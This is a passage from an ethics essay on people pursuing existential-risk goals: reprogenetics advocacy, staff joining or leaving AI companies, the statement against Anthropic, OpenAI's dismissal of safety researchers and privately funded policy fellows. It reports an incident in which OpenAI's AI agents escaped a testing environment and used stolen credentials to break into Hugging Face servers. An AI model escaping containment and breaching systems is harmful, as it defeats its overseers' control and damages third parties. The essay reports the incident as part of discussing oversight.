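The temptation to rush is greater. Suppose researchers want to wait until the first few hundred children are five before offering a new method widely, and that this delays a safe world from year 40 to year 45. With a yearly risk of 5%, the delay lowers humanity's chance of survival by 2.9 percentage points. For a population of eight billion, that is an expected loss of more than 200 million lives. No plausible harm to a few hundred children would outweigh that loss, so anyone who included it in the decision would never wait.

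If Benson-Tilsen is right about AI, the firewall could therefore do great harm. But parents who enrol in a trial need to know that the researchers will stop to check if a child might be at risk, whatever they believe about AI. The number also rests on guesses about events decades away, while the trial's risks would fall on real children.

Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* says that reprogenetics probably doesn't need "end-to-end testing", because billions of living people already provide data on what genes do, and scientists can test most of the cell biology in animals. The data from living people help to show which genes go with which traits, but they can't show whether an egg that scientists grew in a laboratory and edited many times will produce a healthy adult. Benson-Tilsen may well believe the claim for reasons unrelated to AI, but someone who thinks every year counts should have it checked by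 a colleague who is in no hurry.

Benson-Tilsen's stated position on where to develop the technology fits the firewall better, because it would let opponents slow development. When he estimated that strong reprogenetics might be technically possible within five or ten years with between $200 million and $1 billion, a commenter suggested spending the money in a small country willing to take a "hands-off attitude". In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, Benson-Tilsen said he wanted a liberal, diverse democracy to develop the technology first.

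### What to tell parents and children

Parents who choose an embryo rely on a clinic's advice much as John Moore relied on his doctor. A genetic counsellor who hoped to see more geniuses born would have to tell the parents about that hope if it could affect her advice. In an essay on eugenics, Benson-Tilsen asks for unbiased counselling, and unbiased advice about IQ would make only modest claims. Even the communications director of Herasight, which sells embryo selection, told Mother Jones that looking at an embryo's predicted IQ in isolation is "borderline nonsense".

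The children may need protection as well. Benson-Tilsen worries that parents who use the technology might be unusually inclined to enlist their children in their causes. A girl who grows up hearing that she was meant to save the world might come to feel, as some people around CFAR did, that her life matters only if she works on AI. If reprogenetics exists for her benefit, she doesn't owe anyone that work and is free to do something else, such as become a cellist.

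### If smarter people would make things worse

*HIA and X-risk part 2* is Benson-Tilsen's own list of ways the plan could increase the danger. He doesn't believe all of them, but says some give him "real pause". These are among the most serious:

- Research that makes AI more powerful may benefit more from extra intelligence than research that makes it safe. Many people can run experiments on current systems in parallel, while the problems of alignment may have to be solved one after another.
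- AI companies offer money and status, so they may attract many of the new geniuses.
- Regulation depends on patient persuasion and on politicians who are already alive, and neither would speed up much.
- Families willing to use a controversial technology may be unusually willing to break rules, and so may their children.
- A higher IQ doesn't guarantee wisdom. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who gains an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

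A commenter added that millions of people already have an IQ above 145 and that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Benson-Tilsen called this a good question and said he was still thinking it through.

The earlier calculation leaves out these dangers, but they are easy to add. Suppose humanity would reach safety in year 50 without reprogenetics and in year 40 with it, but the first gifted children start work in year 20 and raise the yearly risk from then on.

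| Yearly risk in years 20 to 40 | Chance of reaching safety with reprogenetics | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 12.9% | 7.7% |
| 6% | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| 7% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| 8% | 6.8% | 7.7% |

In this example, reprogenetics does more harm than good once the yearly risk rises above about 7.4%. Nobody knows whether the risk would rise that much, or at all.

If Benson-Tilsen changes his mind, what he should do depends on why. If someone else made AI safe, he could leave, and parents would still have their own reasons to want the technology. But if he became convinced that smarter people would increase the risk of extinction, he couldn't keep promoting reprogenetics on the grounds that it was good for families, because his own principle lets states restrict genetic choices that do extreme harm to other citizens. The firewall should therefore prevent people from using a hoped-for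 benefit to humanity to justify pressure on parents, but it should allow evidence of a danger to humanity into the public debate, as he did by publishing his list.

### Objections from effective altruists

When Benson-Tilsen proposed reprogenetics on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026, one commenter said they were tired of having to object "every 6 months". They argued that any discussion of eugenics there harms the movement's work in poorer countries and drives away members of groups that eugenicists persecuted. Benson-Tilsen replied that he opposes eugenic policies, that reprogenetics has nothing to do with ancestry, and that he would like to hear from anyone it had put off. He conceded that even if the movement's interest wasn't eugenic, newcomers might not be able to tell.

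That concession matters because his reply defends his own views, while the objection is mostly about harm to other people. His essay on eugenics, however good, doesn't help a health worker in Malawi who loses a community's trust. The risk of such harm is a good reason for the movement to keep its distance from the project, but a weaker reason for nobody to pursue it.

Another commenter objected that he wouldn't control how society used the technology. The commenter worried that dictators might misuse it and that people with altered genes might look down on those without them. Benson-Tilsen answered that the children would vary too much to form a distinct class, especially if access were cheap and widespread. He also thought dictators could already force people to use IVF and genetic testing but, as far as he knew, didn't. He admitted that this could change as the technology improved, which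 is a significant concession because he aims to improve it. He hopes international rules and professional norms would help, and says he would oppose work on predicting obedience from genes.

A more sympathetic reader advised Benson-Tilsen to start with disease, move on to intelligence and leave personality until people had got used to the idea. The reader thought the public might reject everything if he proposed it all at once. Benson-Tilsen preferred to discuss all of it now "for the sake of honesty", since people would be thinking about the other traits anyway. He was less sure about the order in which clinics should introduce them.

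He was right to treat these as separate decisions. Clinics could sensibly offer disease prevention first because its benefits are clearer. But advocates who hid their interest in intelligence until the public had accepted the technology would be doing what Gleiberman accuses effective altruists of doing with global poverty.

Benson-Tilsen guesses that about 45% of people favour using reprogenetics to prevent disease and 30% favour using it to increase intelligence. These are rough estimates, not poll results. Even if they are accurate, neither use has majority support, and he aims for a policy that nearly everyone would accept.

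### Founders, funders and their critics

Several companies say they are interested only in disease. Cathy Tie, who founded the embryo-editing company Manhattan Genomics in 2025, said "We draw the line at disease prevention". *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that by September 2026 she was running Origin Genomics, which hopes to show that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes outweigh the risks. Preventive, which also says it won't try to make babies brilliant, started in 2025 with $30 million from investors including OpenAI head Sam Altman and his husband.

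Critics doubt these assurances. Jennifer Denbow, who studies reproductive technology at California Polytechnic State University, told Mother Jones that she wouldn't take the founders at their word, because powerful investors are ultimately interested in intelligence. Fyodor Urnov, who works on gene-editing treatments at Berkeley, said the embryo editors' "sole purpose is 'baby improvement.'" Alexis Komor, a pioneer of genome editing, called the Columbia experiment a "gateway" to enhancement. Tangermann notes that Nucleus, the company that offers parents IQ predictions, supported the research.

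Urnov can't know the sole purpose of everyone in the industry, and some founders have personal reasons to care about disease. Nucleus's founder lost a 15-year-old cousin to what doctors suspected was an inherited heart condition. Denbow's argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on knowing people's motives. Congress bars federal funding for research on embryo editing, so private investors decide which projects go ahead, and a founder who promises to stop at preventing disease may not have the final say.

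The founders of the company Bootstrap Bio were much franker. In 2023 they wrote that they were particularly interested in modifying intelligence, and that everyone's life might depend on a few hundred people learning to control AI. The company later closed for lack of funding. Other founders who share their motive may conclude that frankness scares investors away, though one failure doesn't show that.

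Some people in the industry have expressed the kind of motive that Benson-Tilsen's firewall is meant to exclude. Jonathan Anomaly, Herasight's communications director, worried in a 2018 paper called "Defending Eugenics" that successful women were having too few children, with "bad effects on the gene pool". Benson-Tilsen can keep his own motive from setting his aims, but he can't do this for colleagues who never agreed to the firewall.

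Following Gleiberman, a medical student named Kellis, who introduced an issue of the AMA Journal of Ethics on human extinction, makes the broader accusation that transhumanists have taken over the language of safety to promote their own goals, and that some scholars of existential risk work on projects that perpetuate "harmful eugenics practices". Kellis allows that some might find this account of transhumanists' motives oversimplified. The account doesn't fit Benson-Tilsen well, since he tells the public about AI but doesn't ask them to accept reprogenetics because of it. The worry about eugenic harm still applies to him, because good intentions and full disclosure wouldn't prevent parents from feeling pressure to use the technology once most of their neighbours had.

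Mother Jones asked Benson-Tilsen what would stop billionaire investors from hijacking the work of even a well-intentioned company. He said it was an interesting question that he hadn't thought about much, but his essay on eugenics suggests antitrust laws and open licensing of the technology. Companies could adopt open licences now, before they have valuable patents to protect, so that investors would know the terms when they invested.

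## Working in AI companies and AI policy because of existential risk

Some people who fear advanced AI have gone to work for the companies that build it. One Anthropic employee helps make the company's AI more capable and believes this lowers existential risk overall. The employee also sees around a 25% chance that the work is a "horrible mistake" and immensely harmful, and thinks doing the same job at another AI company would probably be quite bad for the world.

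The 25% figure can't settle whether the employee should stay, because that also depends on how much is at stake each way. If the work does an amount of good $G$ when the employee is right and an amount of harm $H$ when they are wrong, it is worth doing only if

$$0.75\,G > 0.25\,H, \qquad \text{or} \qquad H < 3G.$$

If the harm from being wrong would be more than three times the good from being right, the employee should quit, even though they are probably right. Having colleagues who joined for the same reason doesn't reduce the risk, because if Anthropic hastened a disaster, all of them would have been wrong. In a hospital with a hundred doctors, by contrast, the good ones make up for the few who do harm.

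### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for going to Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a much longer account of the same choice in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025. He had spent almost seven years studying AI risk for Open Philanthropy, and was leaving to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's AI, Claude, should behave. He thought the technology that companies like Anthropic are building had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He thought none of these companies had an adequate plan for building *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, and that a wiser world would forbid them all to try.

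He went anyway, partly because AI companies can do some useful things better than anyone else. They can study the newest models, share credible evidence of danger, set an example for the industry and support regulation, and he thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things. He also went because he had written about AI from a distance for years and expected to learn a great deal from seeing how people build it, even if he didn't stay.

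His third reason concerned what would happen otherwise. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, and he thought he was especially well placed to do this particular job. He added that anyone imagining the industry without Anthropic has to ask what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. The same chain of replacements complicated George's decision about the weapons laboratory.

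Carlsmith thought Anthropic was probably good for the world but didn't base his decision to work there on that. An employee normally strengthens what the organisation already does, so working for a harmful organisation is usually harmful. But he knew people doing valuable safety work at organisations he trusted much less than Anthropic. His reasoning seems right for someone whose job is to find dangerous behaviour in models. It gives less support to an employee who makes the models more capable, because that work adds directly to what the critics object to.

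One reader replied that the post read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith could do more by campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith supports such restraint, but he thinks some people also need to learn how to make AI safe, since the main purpose of a pause would be to allow time for that work.

### Speed, endorsement, money and changing one's mind

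People who join an AI company may bring dangerous AI closer. Suppose each extra year of preparation would cut the chance of human extinction by two percentage points. Someone who brings superintelligence forward by a day would raise that chance by $2/365$, or about 0.0055 percentage points, which for eight billion people means about 440,000 deaths in expectation. The two-point figure is invented, and by the same arithmetic, anyone who gave the world an extra day to prepare would save as many people. Still, an employee who speeds up the work needs a definite account of how they also make it safer, because on their own view of the risk, even a small speedup does considerable harm in expectation.

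A company is hardest to influence when it has the most to lose. Carlsmith is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business, though he thinks the time may come when it should drop out of the race. A reader asked whether investors wouldn't replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei, with someone who would maximise profits. As the reader understood it, a trust controlled three of the five board seats in November 2024, so investors couldn't do this alone, but a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust first.

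In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had attracted safety-minded people to the company. An Anthropic employee defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if its competitors didn't make similar ones. The employee also conceded that it had been easy to think the policy was binding. Anyone who took a job there because they thought so has good reason to reconsider staying.

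When someone worried about existential risk joins an AI company, it also makes the company look safer. Carlsmith accepts that his choice is partly an endorsement, since he would have felt less comfortable at some of Anthropic's competitors. He published his disagreements to show the limits of that endorsement. This works for people who read the several thousand words and two dozen footnotes, but an investor who hears only that a well-known critic of AI has joined Anthropic won't learn about his doubts.

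Employees may also own shares. A reader of the same post on LessWrong asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking them, when his work might lead him to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe. Carlsmith replied that he kept his finances in a state where he could afford to leave and to see the shares lose value, though he acknowledged that some risk of distortion remained. The reader had the better argument, because the most direct remedy is for people who judge whether a model is safe to own no shares in the company that makes it. Promising the shares to charity wouldn't remove the conflict, because someone who plans to fund AI safety research with them still wants the price to rise, and may find that wish easier to excuse.

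Employees' views can also change gradually, because they spend their days with people who have made the same choice. Carlsmith planned to keep in touch with people who disagreed, and he had already published his main views, so others can see if his views shift. He refused to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since he might learn something. That is reasonable, but he would still need to tell whether his views had changed because he learned something or because of the people around him. An employee could write down, before starting, what would make them leave. Carlsmith did this for one subject, saying he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing publicly as he wished, but he gave no comparable test for Anthropic's conduct.

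### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They say the company uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for regulation that suits it. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the statement gained more than 1,000 signatures within a week and that the share sale raised over $81 billion, the most in history.

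Anthropic says it competes in order to improve the whole industry. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson describing "a race to the top on safety", meaning that the company shows it is possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that others compete on safety too. The spokesperson commented generally and did not answer the statement point by point.

There is evidence for and against this theory. After Anthropic gave outside evaluators wider access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that his company would do the same. But Anthropic dropped its pause commitments, mainly because competitors had not copied them.

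Someone can warn about a technology while building it without contradiction if they honestly believe that it is dangerous, that others will build it anyway and that it is better to be among them. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The charge about branding is more serious, because outsiders who can't inspect the company's work have to rely on its reputation. If it attracted staff and supporters with promises that sounded firmer than they were, those people have a fair complaint even if every sentence in the policy was true.

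The range of signatories makes the statement striking but also harder to interpret. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that they include safety researchers and *accelerationists*, who want AI built as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement, presumably doesn't think Anthropic is moving too quickly. Igor Babuschkin runs his own AI company. They can all support the complaint about one company gathering too much power, so the list is better evidence of widespread distrust than of agreement about what Anthropic should do.

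Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, signed it too. Writing as So8res (2026), he argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that anyone who builds a technology that threatens everyone, because they could do it more safely than a competitor, has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He doesn't claim to know whether building it for that reason is right. His standard is demanding and useful for employees as well. If they build the technology because "someone else would build it", they should want that to stop being true, and they should be able to say what they or their company have done about it recently.

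The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, but thinks it can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires. An employee who wants to be at the least dangerous company can accept this and stay, but it should trouble one who joined because they thought Anthropic was safe.

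### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation.

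Korbak, Wang and Balesni explained their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X.

| Researcher | Reason given for the dismissal, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact at OpenAI | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
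| Mikita Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared company secrets |
| Jasmine Wang, who co-led work on showing that models are safe | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening the email within minutes |

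Korbak said that OpenAI gave its reason for firing him only in conversation, without details. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's new models to the press. Balesni believed that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI rejected this. It said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that each of them had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations,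 which included keeping outside auditors inside the company. METR declined to comment.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers mishandled, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) notes that no known outside review has tested either account. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition to slow AI development, and OpenAI clearly didn't dismiss them all, which is some evidence against simple retaliation. But Wang had coined the petition's key term, "pacing", and a company that wanted to discourage dissent would only need to fire a few people.

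The two accounts may also both be partly true. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. That makes an honest mistake easy to imagine and OpenAI's talk of "clear policies" less convincing in Korbak's case, but it has no bearing on Wang's, which concerns an email account.

### What an employee owes the company, evaluators and the public

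A person who takes a job at an AI company to protect the public still owes the company competent work and respect for its legitimate secrets. Caring about humanity doesn't entitle anyone to read a colleague's email or to pass on the design of an unreleased model. Wang says she opened the message by accident and reported it herself, so her case depends on facts that outsiders can't check rather than on any disagreement about this principle.

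Employees owe evaluators truthful answers and a fair picture of whatever the company has agreed to let them examine. METR's report was valuable only if OpenAI's staff were candid with METR, because most readers could never see the records. An employee who hid a serious failure to protect the company would be misleading everyone who relied on the report. But employees can be candid about an incident without handing over unrelated business plans, and one who isn't sure what to share should ask for an answer in writing. Korbak and colleagues recommended that OpenAI set out how its staff may work with outside organisations. Clear rules would also protect the company, because it could show which rule an employee had broken.

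Employees also shouldn't support public claims about safety that they believe are false. If they discover a grave danger and their managers won't act, they may have to tell people outside the organization. They should then disclose only what those people need to address the danger. For example, they can usually tell a regulator that a model has broken out of its test environment without sharing the model's code.

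These duties conflict less often than the phrase "divided loyalty" suggests. OpenAI had invited METR to investigate, so by Korbak's account, he served both when he answered METR's questions fully. The duties conflict when the company wants the credibility of an outside investigation but would prefer the investigators to know less. An employee can then tell their managers that the evaluators need the information and refuse to sign off on a report that leaves it out, since privately choosing a side wouldn't resolve the conflict.

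### Open dissent, resignation and secret sabotage

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of data. He resigned in September 2026 with a post, quoted in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, but stayed in his job.

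Both men were open about what they thought, so their employer could argue back, reassign Hubinger or change its plans. Each also told the public something the other couldn't. Coxon gave up his job, which made it hard to dismiss him as protecting his position. Hubinger showed that a person responsible for solving the problem didn't think the company had solved it.

Suppose an engineer shares Coxon's fears but neither speaks up nor leaves. Instead, she secretly puts small errors into the training code to slow the company down. This may prevent some harm, but it also makes the system less predictable for the colleagues who test its safety, and they won't know why it behaves strangely. Nobody can tell her if she has misjudged the danger, because nobody knows what she is doing. And because she keeps her salary and shares, her conduct doesn't show that her fears are sincere.

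If the sabotage were discovered, it would harm people who had done nothing wrong. After the false vaccination campaign in Abbottabad, parents had reason to doubt every vaccinator. A company that caught a saboteur would likewise have reason to doubt everyone who had ever expressed concern about AI, and might keep them away from the most important systems. It might also shut out evaluators. The engineer could avoid this by openly refusing to work on a project she thinks too dangerous. Refusing also slows the project, and it lets her managers decide what to do next.

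Resigning has drawbacks too. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November 2026, and former staff told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. If the worried people leave, those who remain will be less inclined to object. But a resignation can reach people an internal memo would not. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention after Coxon's post, followed by calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies. Coxon's case is exceptional, because most people who resign on principle have no such audience, and the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed many people.

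Whether to stay or leave depends a good deal on the job. A safety researcher who is free to publish bad news has more reason to stay than someone who mainly makes models more powerful. Either should consider leaving if they notice they have stopped saying things they would have said before joining.

### Privately paid staff in government offices

People worried about AI have also gone into government, sometimes with a salary from a private donor. In October 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit funded by Open Philanthropy, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination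 and towards speculative disasters, and that the rules they favoured might help the leading AI companies. Moskovitz had been an early investor in one of those companies, Anthropic.

Horizon answered that it didn't pursue particular policies or select fellows for their belief in long-term risks, and that its fellows held varied views. Defenders could also point out that Congress has few technical experts, and that scientific societies have paid for fellows there for decades. These are fair points, but a funder can influence policy without giving fellows instructions. It can choose a programme whose applicants mostly share its concerns, and the fellows may hope to work afterwards for organisations it supports.

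Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to pay for AI fellows, six of them, in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. These companies had far more money at stake in AI legislation than any charity did. Their fellows may have been as conscientious as Horizon's, but anyone who thought that Open Philanthropy's money compromised a fellow should have thought the same about Nvidia's money.

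As in John Moore's case, an interest matters if it could affect the advice, whether the motive is charitable or commercial. A fellow who thinks AI may kill everyone has a strong reason to steer a senator towards that subject, and a fellow who expects to return to a technology company has a reason to steer the senator away from costly rules. A sensible rule for both would require each office to publish who pays its fellows, have a permanent member of staff supervise them, and keep them off any matter in which their funder has a direct financial stake.

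The fellow also has duties. Suppose she took the post because of extinction risk and is asked for a briefing on software that rejects job applicants because of their race. She should work on it as carefully as she would on a briefing about superintelligence, because the senator's constituents need it just as much. If the senator opposes an AI bill that the fellow hopes will pass, the fellow can say why she disagrees, but she then has to either help the senator make the best case against the bill or ask for other work.

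Horizon has continued to place fellows since 2023, and Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. AI companies have sought influence more directly. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises an author who accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken or block strong safety laws in the European Union, California and New York while presenting itself as a supporter of oversight. Anthropic's record is more mixed. It asked for changes to California's SB 1047, then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed a later state safety law, SB 53.

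By October 2026 Anthropic had drafted its own federal bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz judged it stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He didn't think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. People could at least read the draft, see whose it was and argue with each clause, which they can't do with the advice a fellow gives a senator in private, whoever pays the fellow's salary.
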